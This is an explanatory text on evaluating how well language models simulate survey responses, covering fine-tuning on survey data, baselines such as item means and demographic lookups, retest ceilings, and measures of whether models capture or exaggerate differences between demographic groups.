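The largest improvements on OpinionQA have come from training models on other survey results. Suh and colleagues trained four base models on SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 pairs of a group and its response distribution, to minimise the KL divergence from the human percentages to the model's token probabilities. They chose this direction of the divergence because it heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose.

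They report that this reduced the earth mover's distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method. The averages in their table give reductions of 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, so the 46% may come from a different calculation. Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between its error with a persona prompt and the error expected from sampling noise alone.

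These are the OpinionQA results. The persona-prompt column shows the best of three formats for each model.

| Model | Persona prompt | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |

With a persona prompt, Llama-2-7B was barely better than a uniform guess, which had an error of 0.178. After the training, it did better than a prompted model ten times its size. The improvement is substantial, but it would look modest as an alignment score, rising from 0.83 to 0.89. Comparing papers therefore requires knowing whether each one reports a percentage reduction in error or a change in a score that starts near 0.8.

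More training data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement for the three smaller models. Suh and colleagues estimate that bringing Mistral-7B's distance down to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data as they had.

Suh and colleagues also tried training on the earth mover's distance. This gave a similar distance but a worse KL divergence, so they kept KL divergence as the training objective. It also works for questions without ordered options.

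Their comparison includes Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models trained on texts from different communities. On OpinionQA, it reduced how often the model's top option differed from the group's most common answer, from 72.7% to 55.6% of cases. But its earth mover's distance was 0.285, far worse than a uniform guess, because it put too much probability on one option.

### Newer models

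SimBench's headline score of 40.80 comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still cites that figure as the score of the best current models. Most evidence about newer models uses other measures.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares the pooled predictions of two newer Claude models and two Llama models with the whole population's answers. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences when the models gave one answer per respondent and when they gave percentages (lower is better):

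| Model | US survey, one answer | US survey, percentages | World Values Survey, one answer | World Values Survey, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

(The last figure for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because 85% of its replies were invalid.)

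The percentages predicted for the US survey are good, with a divergence of 0.011 to 0.017, about the same as predicting 50/30/10/10 for the 40/30/20/10 group. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave single answers to the World Values Survey, its divergence was 0.382, close to that of predicting "strongly agree" for everyone in the 40/30/20/10 group. However, these figures are for whole populations, so errors about different groups can cancel out.

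With single answers, the smallest and weakest model had the most realistic distribution on both surveys, but it got the fewest individual answers right on the US survey. Its distribution may have been more realistic simply because its answers varied more.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on 63 experimental social science studies and tested on 15 others. Chiron's normalised error on response distributions was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the models without this training. Three leading general-purpose models had larger errors than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a weaker model. In one study, each of the three gave the same answer every time within an experimental condition.

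Specialised models can also rank very differently depending on the elicitation method. *BehaviorBench* used the earth mover's distance to score predictions on nine tasks. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when its simulated answers were tallied and last when it wrote percentages.

### Relationships between answers and characteristics

Simulated answers can match the real distribution even when the wrong people give them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested this with a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They scored how well each person told true claims from false ones, then compared the real and simulated scores in two ways. They calculated the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, and they measured how closely the scores' relationships with 12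 characteristics, such as age and political orientation, matched those in the real data, with 1 for perfect agreement.

One method put the answers of five real respondents in the prompt and asked for all 36 ratings at once. It had the second-best distribution of the six methods, with an earth mover's distance of 0.23, but the worst relationships, with an agreement of 0.51. Asking about each claim separately, without examples, gave a worse distribution (0.48) but much better relationships (0.80). A fine-tuned model did best on both measures (0.17 and 0.85), so a method can do well on both. But a researcher who chose between the two prompts by earth mover's distance alone would have picked the one that misrepresented who could tell true claims from false ones.

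## Setting baselines and ceilings for the score

An accuracy of 59% could be impressive on one set of items and poor on another. To interpret it, you need to know what simple methods score on the same people and items (the *baselines*) and the highest score any method could reach (the *ceiling*).

### Building the baselines

| Baseline | What it predicts for each person | Human answers it needs |
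|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Every option is equally likely | None |
| Question marginal | The most common answer to the item | Other people's answers to the same item |
| Item mean | The average answer to the item | Other people's answers to the same item |
| Demographic lookup | The most common answer among people with the same attributes | Other people's answers to the same item, and their attributes |
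| Logistic regression | The most likely answer given the person's attributes | Other people's answers to the same item, and their attributes |
| Question similarity | The answer that best fits what the person said about a similar question | The same person's answers to other items |

A uniform guess depends only on the number of options, so it is usually easy to beat. The question marginal is harder to beat. It should be the best constant prediction for the chosen measure, which is the most common answer for exact match, the median for normalised accuracy, and the full percentages for the Brier or log score.

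A demographic lookup sorts respondents into cells by shared attributes and predicts each cell's most common answer. Using more attributes makes the cells more informative but smaller and noisier, so a lookup needs a rule for *backing off* to a coarser group when a cell has too few people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* requires at least 20 people per cell. For the US General Social Survey, its lookup starts with people who share the respondent's degree, race, sex and political views. If there are too few, it backs off to people with the same degree and race, and then to the question marginal. For the World Values Survey, it starts with country, education and age group, then backs off to country alone.

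A strict cut-off ignores a cell of 19 people completely and trusts a cell of 20 completely. A smoother alternative is to mix the two groups' percentages:

$$\hat p = \frac{n\,p_{\text{cell}} + m\,p_{\text{coarse}}}{n + m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the cell and $m$ is a constant the tester chooses. Suppose 60% of a cell and 40% of the coarser group support a policy. With $m = 20$, the lookup predicts 47% if the cell has 10 people and 58% if it has 200.

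Logistic regression copes better with many attributes. It gives each attribute value its own effect on each answer and adds the effects up:

$$\ln\frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{P(y = 1 \mid x)} = a_k + b_k \cdot x$$

In this formula, $x$ lists the person's attributes as zeros and ones, and the model estimates $a_k$ and $b_k$ for each option $k$. It estimates the effect of being a woman from all the women in the data, instead of only those in one small cell. However, this basic version leaves out interactions, such as sex having a larger effect among older people than younger people.

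The tester has to build every baseline from one set of respondents and score it on another. Otherwise, a lookup cell with one member would return that person's own answer and always be right. The tester can split the respondents in half, or split them into five parts and predict each part from the other four, which leaves more data for building the baseline.

### Four models against a lookup table

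*When Synthetic Users Fail* applies these baselines to 10 items from the US General Social Survey from 2016 to 2024, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks, and to 16 World Values Survey items from 63 countries. The researchers built the baselines from half of the respondents (14,704 in the General Social Survey and 91,774 in the World Values Survey) and drew about 100 people per item from the other half. They spread this sample over combinations of degree and race in the US survey and over countries in the World Values Survey. The accuracies are therefore not estimates for an ordinary sample, but the models and the baselines were tested on the same people.

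Four models predicted each person's answer, twice as a single answer and twice as percentages. The table gives exact-match accuracy. For the percentage predictions, the option with the highest percentage counts as the model's answer. The uniform-guess figures are calculated from the number of options on each item.

| Predictor | US survey, one answer | US survey, percentages | World Values Survey, one answer | World Values Survey, percentages |
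|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 39.2% | 39.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

(These accuracies leave out invalid replies, which were common when Llama-3.1-8B gave percentages for either survey and when Haiku gave them for the World Values Survey.)

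No model beat the lookup on the US survey, and on the World Values Survey every model scored 11 to 22 points below it. Haiku scored barely better than a uniform guess on that survey when it gave single answers.

To see which gaps could be due to chance, the researchers used a *paired bootstrap*. They randomly resampled the scored answers with replacement and calculated the difference between the model's accuracy and the lookup's. They repeated this 500 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. Because both are scored on the same answers, a sample with many hard items lowers both accuracies and leaves the difference about the same. For Sonnet's percentages on the US survey, the interval ran from 2.8 points below the lookup to 2.2 points above it, so the gap could be due to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B's single answers, it ran from 12.0 to 6.7 points below. On the World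 Values Survey, every interval was entirely below zero.

Logistic regression was a stronger baseline than the lookup, scoring 62.2% on the US survey. This is probably in part because it used all seven attributes in the prompt, including age and party, while the lookup used at most four. Those four attributes make about 210 cells, with an average of about 20 people in each cell per item, so the lookup must often have fallen back on degree and race. The language models also had all seven attributes but still didn't beat the lookup.

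When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options in the US survey, Haiku's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.6%, which is higher than the lookup's but still lower than the regression's. The finding that no model beat the lookup therefore holds only for the original order. It is safer to conclude that the better models and the lookup are about equally accurate on these items.

Partial credit and proper scoring rules also put the lookup ahead, but by much less. Lower is better for all the measures in this table:

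| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against the lookup | US survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in scale steps | 0.60 against 0.54 | 1.84 against 1.74 |
| Log score | 0.84 against 0.81 | 1.88 against 1.85 |
| Brier score | 0.52 against 0.50 | 0.81 against 0.74 |

Eleven of the 16 World Values Survey items have ten-point scales, so near misses probably explain much of the 11-to-22-point gap in exact match. But the lookup predicted the most common answer, and its mean absolute error would probably have been even lower if it had predicted the median. The models may have done worse partly because they exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, an effect the paper measures separately.

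### How high a score can go

For group-level predictions, sampling noise in the human figures sets the ceiling. Suh and colleagues estimated it by resampling respondents. A simpler method is to split a group's respondents into two random halves and score one half's percentages as a prediction of the other's. This overstates the noise because both halves are smaller samples than the full group. If the standard error for the full group is $s$, each half has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of $2s$, so dividing the distance between the halves by two corrects the estimate. On the NRA item, for example, two halves of a group of 500 would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.048, while a perfect prediction would differ from the full group's figures by about 0.024.

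For individual-level predictions, the ceiling depends on how consistently people answer, and measuring that requires asking them the same questions twice. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,058 Americans. They answered 500 questions over three waves, on topics including demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and repeated 88 of them in a fourth wave. The repeated questions came from 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at given prices, so most are not ordinary opinion items. Participants' second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of 81.72%, using exact agreement for two-option questions and normalised accuracy for the rest.

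A model can score above 81.72%, so that figure is not a ceiling, because a model can predict a person's answer better than their own earlier answer does. If someone says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood, two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicts "yes" for this person will be right 80% of the time. The earlier answer is a worse predictor because it also varies with the person's mood.

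*Item-Mean Surrogates* uses the repeated answers to calculate a true ceiling. It splits the answer that person $p$ gives to item $i$ on occasion $t$ into parts, which in simplified form are

$$z_{pit} = m_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pit}$$

The item mean $m_i$ is the average answer to the item. The *person signal* $\theta_p$ is someone's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others across all items. The *person-by-item signal* $\gamma_{pi}$ is the stable part of the answer that is particular to that person on that item, such as liking jazz more than most people do. The rest, $\varepsilon_{pit}$, is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

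After you subtract the item means, the correlation between the first and second answers is the share of the remaining variance that is stable:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\gamma}{\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon} = 0.612$$

The *retest ceiling* for the 49 *Twin-2K-500* items with ordered answers is 61.2%. No predictor could explain more of the variance in answers than this, because the rest is unpredictable noise. Participants answered these items twice, a median of about four weeks apart. A person's earlier answer explains only 0.612², or about 37%, of the variance because it also contains noise.

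The stable 61.2% consists of 6.4 points of person signal and 54.8 points of person-by-item signal, so how people differ depends mostly on the question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, given each participant's other survey answers in its prompt, captured about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the person-by-item signal, so much of what the model missed is predictable in principle.

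### Item means beat the models in four datasets

The same paper compares models with the item mean on four datasets. The first two are *Twin-2K-500* and what the paper calls the Megastudy, a set of 19 new studies from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) with people from the *Twin-2K-500* pool. In both, the model acted as a *digital twin*, predicting a real person's answers from that person's earlier ones. The third is Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions for four ANES attitude items. The fourth, SocSci210, combines 210 social science experiments. Researchers trained its model, Socrates, on 170 of them and tested it on the other 40.

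The researchers calculated each item mean from other participants' answers, using the five-part split. The table also gives the squared correlation after subtracting item means, which they call the *de-meaned R²*.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500*, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
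| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean scored higher in every dataset, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Predicting each item's median would probably have scored even higher. The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful, and the last column covers only items with ordered answers.

In the last column, the item mean is more accurate than all four models, even though it contains no information about who is answering and the models have at least a little. This is because the errors in the models' average predictions outweigh what they gain from knowing something about the person. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1's average prediction for a Megastudy item was off by a mean of 8.6 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's for a *Twin-2K-500* item by 11.5 points.

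If you have the human mean for each item, you can improve on it slightly by adding a suitably scaled version of the model's prediction of how the person differs from that mean. This reduces the squared error by a share equal to the de-meaned R², or about 5% in *Twin-2K-500*.

The researchers also fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, to the same records of participants' earlier answers. Its de-meaned R² was 15.4% in *Twin-2K-500* and 9.0% in the Megastudy, compared with 5.3% and 4.4% for the language models. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the target item. Still, its results show that the earlier answers contain much more information about individuals than the language models used.

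You can also calculate the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions separately for each item. Predicting which items get high answers doesn't raise this correlation. The average was about 0.20 in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, and the median was 0.03 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), according to *Item-Mean Surrogates*.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* reviews 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those reported an item-mean baseline.

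### Dividing by retest accuracy

Several well-known results are reported as a percentage of retest accuracy, which measures how consistently people answer the same questions twice. This percentage can be high even for random guessing. Toubia and colleagues reported that their digital twins' accuracy of 71.72% was about 88% of the retest accuracy, but random guessing had an accuracy of 59.17% on the same questions, or 72% of the retest accuracy.

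When *Item-Mean Surrogates* repeated the calculation with an item mean, the figures were:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 89.0% |
| Item mean | 75.56 | 92.6% |
| Participants' own answers | 81.63 | 100% |

Dividing by retest accuracy corrects for the top of the scale but not the bottom. To correct for both, you can calculate

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

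This is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling. The SimBench score has the same form, with a uniform guess as the baseline and a perfect prediction as the ceiling. With random guessing as the baseline and retest accuracy as a rough ceiling, Toubia and colleagues' original figures give 0.56. With the item mean as the baseline, the figures in the table give −0.48. Both scores are for the same model, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a figure like 0.56.

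Other models haven't done much better on this dataset. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B, and found accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations for single items were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

The best-known score of this kind is 85%, from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers divided the model's accuracy for each person by how accurately that person repeated their own answers, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain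 in *Synthetic Personalities*. The 85% is therefore relative to the participants' own consistency, but it is easy to misread as the share of answers the model got right.

A model can score 85% without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 68% of people say yes to a question and people repeat their answers 80% of the time. Predicting "yes" for everyone is right 68% of the time, which is 85% of the retest accuracy. Park and colleagues did not report an item-mean baseline, so we can't tell how close a constant prediction would have come to their 85%. We can't infer this from the 92.6% in *Twin-2K-500*, because that dataset has different questions and its scoring gives more partial credit.

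Simulations that used only demographics reached about 70% on the same measure, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interviews added about 15 points. Part of that gain could come from predicting the typical answer better, without any improvement in telling people apart. Park and colleagues later reported 83% with interviews, 82% with survey answers and 86% with both.

The current version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), also lists correlations for single items, which help to answer this. These are four of its results for GPT-4o:

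| Subject of the item | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a communist should be allowed to teach in a college | 67% | 85% | 0.20 |
| Spending on improving conditions for Black Americans | 64% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Spending on highways and bridges | 44% | 61% | 0.14 |
| Whether the person has moved since they were 16 | 75% | 85% | 0.72 |

The first two items look equally successful if you divide the model's accuracy by retest accuracy. The correlations show that the model predicted well who favoured more spending on Black Americans, but poorly who would let a communist teach. It also did well on whether people had moved, which many of them probably mentioned in the interview. The predictions clearly reflect some information about individuals, but 85% is a poor measure of how much.

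### When nobody has answered the question yet

To calculate an item mean, a lookup or a regression, you need people's answers to the item you want to predict. This is a good objection to most of these baselines, because someone who uses a simulator usually doesn't have those answers, and if they did, they might not need the simulator. Jia and colleagues left out majority-answer baselines for this reason, calling them "oracle" references.

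Seen this way, some of the results above look better for the models. On the US survey, the lookup used about 4,300 people's answers to each item, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the question and the person's attributes, although the survey's results may have been in its training data. A model that tied with the lookup would be quite useful to someone who has no survey answers.

But the objection only concerns whether a model is useful. The item mean is still needed to interpret the score, because it shows how much accuracy is possible without knowing anything about the individual. If a company says its simulated customers are 76% accurate and a constant prediction gets 77%, the 76% is not evidence that the simulation can tell customers apart, even if the company could not have known the constant in advance. The baselines are also fair in some uses. For example, a researcher who has surveyed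 1,000 people and wants to predict how others would answer the same questions can build a lookup or a regression from those responses.

At the group level, models can sometimes beat baselines like these. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a simulator on questions that were not in its training data but came from the same families of surveys. Its average total variation distance was 0.0449, compared with 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.0556 for the national figure. On another set of new questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt, scored 0.0331, better than the simulator's 0.0468.

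A tester still has several fair baselines for a question that nobody has answered. A uniform guess is always available but easy to beat. The same model without a persona is a better baseline, since comparing the two scores shows how much the description of the person adds. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model with no persona gets many answers right, because many items have a typical answer that the model can predict. If an earlier survey included a similar question, its results are another baseline, which a competent analyst would look up anyway.

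When you know how the same people answered other questions, you can also use the similarity between questions to predict their answers. Someone who says they would enjoy an automated car will probably also say they intend to use one, and you can guess this from the wording of the questions alone. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested whether language models predict answers better than this method does. They kept 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers to a survey about automated cars (22 questions, 500 people) or light electric vehicles (21 questions, 426 people), and predicted the rest.

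Their baseline joins the question with each possible answer to form a sentence, then converts each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the answer whose embedding is closest to that of an answer the person already gave. The researchers built one version with SBERT, an open embedding model, and one with Google's Gemini embeddings. They compared both with the language models Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small. They scored the predictions with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large errors count more than small ones.

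All three language models beat both baselines on the survey about automated cars, however many answers they were given. Their advantage was smaller on the other survey. With 80% of the answers, only Gemini 3.7 Flash was significantly better than the baselines. With 50%, both Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were, and with 20%, or about four answers per person, none of the models was. When half the answers were known, the baselines' kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.41 on the two surveys, and the language models scored from 0.54 to 0.62 in a smaller check with 100 people.

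The SBERT baseline could have been stronger. Letting it consider the 11 most similar answers instead of one raised its kappa on the first survey from 0.34 to 0.42. The Gemini baseline barely changed, so this wouldn't have closed the gap on that survey. The researchers suggest that the models did better there because its data are public and its subject is widely studied, while the second survey's data are not online. With few known answers and an unfamiliar subject, the models did not measurably improve on a comparison of the questions' wording. The study has no item-mean baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the models' agreement came from knowing which statements are popular.

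None of these comparisons measures how much human data a simulation could replace. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out the same gap in existing benchmarks of digital twins. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) offers one way to measure this, by expressing a model's accuracy as a number of people. If 40% of people support a policy but 60% of a model's simulated respondents do, a 95% confidence interval from ten simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%, but one from 1,000 is too narrow to include it. You can simulate more answers with a more accurate model before the interval misses the true figure.

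The researchers start with questions that people have already answered. For each number of simulated answers, they check how often the resulting interval contains the human average, and they pick the largest number for which the intervals rarely miss it. They widen the intervals to allow for the model's errors, then divide by the widening factor to get the equivalent number of people. On 385 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people for estimating the average American answer. On questions about whether pupils would solve maths problems, none of the eight models tested was worth much more than 20.

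For comparison, if you asked 58 random people the NRA question, the share who said "too much" would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The figure of 58 is cautious because the intervals had to be right for about 95% of the questions, so it depends more on the model's worst errors than on its typical ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could be equivalent to more people. A tester can use such a figure for a new question without having any answers to it, but only if the question resembles those in the calibration set.

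## Testing whether the model captures differences between groups

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model captures differences between groups, because a model can come close to the right percentages for every group and still be wrong about how the groups differ. People often use simulations to learn about these differences, for example to find out which age group likes a product most.

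### Three wrong predictions with the same accuracy

Suppose 40% of people under 35 support a policy, along with 50% of people aged 35 to 64 and 60% of people aged 65 and over. Three models make these predictions:

| | Under 35 | 35 to 64 | 65 and over | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 50% | 60% | |
| Same for all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7 points |
| Exaggerated | 30% | 50% | 70% | 6.7 points |
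| Misassigned | 40% | 60% | 50% | 6.7 points |

All three sets of predictions have an average accuracy of 0.93 and, if the groups are the same size, get the overall support of 50% exactly right. But they would lead someone planning a campaign to different conclusions. The "same for all" predictions make age look irrelevant, the exaggerated ones double the gap between young and old, and the misassigned ones make the middle-aged look like the strongest supporters.

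### Accuracy, adaptability and structure

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose three measures that tell these cases apart, each calculated for one question at a time. Let $s_i$ be the survey's response distribution for group $i$, $m_i$ the model's, and $d$ the earth mover's distance divided by the length of the scale. On a yes/no question, $d$ is just the difference between two percentages.

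*Accuracy* is OpinionQA's alignment score, averaged over the $n$ groups:

$$S_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(s_i, m_i)$$

*Adaptability* measures whether the model's groups are as far apart as the real ones. It compares the median distance between pairs of groups in the model with the median in the survey:

$$A = \frac{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(m_i, m_j)}{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(s_i, s_j)}, \qquad S_{\text{adapt}} = \min(A,\, 1/A)$$

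If $A$ is below 1, the model compresses the differences, and if $A$ is above 1, the model exaggerates them. A model that halves the differences gets the same score, 0.5, as one that doubles them.

*Structure* measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart. It is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the survey's list of pairwise distances and the model's, with negative values set to zero:

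$$S_{\text{struct}} = \max(0, \rho)$$

The *Population Fidelity Score* is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{PFS} = (S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}$$

For the age example, with one more set of predictions added, the scores are:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all (50/50/50) | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
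| Exaggerated (30/50/70) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Misassigned (40/60/50) | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed (60/50/40) | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

da Silva and colleagues chose a geometric mean so that a model can't make up for a failure on one measure with a good score on another. With an ordinary average, the misassigned predictions would get 0.64.

The predictions in the last row swap the answers of young and old people, yet they get the highest score in the table. Structure depends only on how far apart the groups are, and the swap leaves every distance unchanged. Accuracy falls a little, but taking the cube root removes most of that drop from the score. A model that confused Democrats with Republicans could therefore get a high PFS, so a tester should also check which group is higher on each question.

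Sampling noise affects these measures too. Da Silva and colleagues divided 26,981 respondents to the World Values Survey into 687 cells for the happiness question, an average of 39 people per cell. On an evenly split yes/no question, samples of that size from two groups with identical opinions would differ by about 9 percentage points on average, by chance. Even a perfect model would therefore have a structure score below 1. If it gave its predictions as probabilities, which have no sampling noise, it would also appear to compress the differences slightly.

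### High accuracy with almost no structure

The cells and prompts come from *Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025). The paper covered five countries and four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. Each cell combines country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

da Silva and colleagues ran six open-weight models on these questions, each in its original form and after training on German or Mexican survey answers. They added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model, Mixtral-8x7B. Counting each question and elicitation method separately gives 164 combinations. The median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations, and accuracy never was.

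A prediction that ignores demographics beats an accuracy of 0.83. Da Silva and colleagues averaged the cells' response distributions and predicted that average for every cell. This "survey centre" had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and only seven of the 164 combinations beat it. In 52 combinations, the model's average error was more than twice the survey centre's.

The survey centre has a PFS of zero because it contains no differences between groups. If the survey data are available, it is still a better choice than nearly all of these models for someone who needs a reasonable percentage for each group. It is useless for finding where opinion divides, but a model with a structure score of 0.06 is hardly better.

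The medians may understate how well the best current models do, because most of the models are small and 96 of the 164 combinations are fine-tuned versions. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra had a PFS of 0.73, which implies a structure score of at least 0.46, while an old GPT-3 model scored zero. On the other three questions, Terra scored between 0.27 and 0.42. The survey centre is least accurate on religious attendance, so the cells differ most there and a model has more structure to capture.

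A benchmark that scores only country averages would miss some effects of the fine-tuning. Training on Mexican answers moved the models' average for Mexico 0.038 closer to the survey's, but the average PFS within Mexico fell by 0.010. The training also reduced the differences between the models' answers for different Mexican groups, with median adaptability falling from 0.62 to 0.42.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found similar problems when comparing three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Giving every group the survey's average answer was again more accurate than using the models' group-specific answers, and the models rarely identified which groups differed most. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of these groups are small, so noisier survey figures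 could partly explain the lower accuracy.

On SimBench, scores fell when Hu and colleagues specified a group, and they fell most for groups defined by religiosity. We can't tell from a lower score whether the model ignored religiosity or exaggerated its effect, because either error increases total variation distance.

### The stereotyping index

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explains. This share, called $\eta^2$ (eta-squared), is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. The *stereotyping index* is the share in the model's answers minus the share in people's answers:

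$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

On the gun-access item, 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans answered "a great deal", and party explained just under 10% of the variance. If a model predicted 60% and 10%, party would explain 27% of the variance in its answers, and the index would be about +0.18. A model that gave both parties the same answers would have an index of about −0.10.

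Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven categories from liberal to conservative. On whether women should stay at home while men work, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

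These are extreme cases. Excluding one unusable result, the median index for each model and prompt was between +0.03 and +0.14. The US figures are also based on only three questions, because $\eta^2$ requires answers that form a scale.

Chance can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%, but it could partly explain the smaller values. The human shares come from the full surveys, while the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question. In a sample that small, seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variation even if the answers had nothing to do with politics. The paper also finds exaggeration with Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't treat the answers as numbers, but that measure is biased upwards in small samples too, so this check doesn't rule out chance. It would be fairer to calculate the human shares from the same 100 or so respondents.

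Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoid this problem by comparing models with human samples of the same size. They gave models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and used up to three US surveys per model. They also separated two reasons why party might explain too much. The parties' average answers could be too far apart, or the people within each party could be too alike. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of the human value:

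| | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.39–1.84 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.46–3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.56–1.76 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.21–4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (one survey) | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

For GPT-6.1-Sol, both reasons matter about equally. If party explains 10% of the variation among people, multiplying the gap between parties by 2.23 would raise that share to 36%, and shrinking the spread within each party to 0.41 of its real size would raise it to 40%. Both changes together would raise it to 77%.

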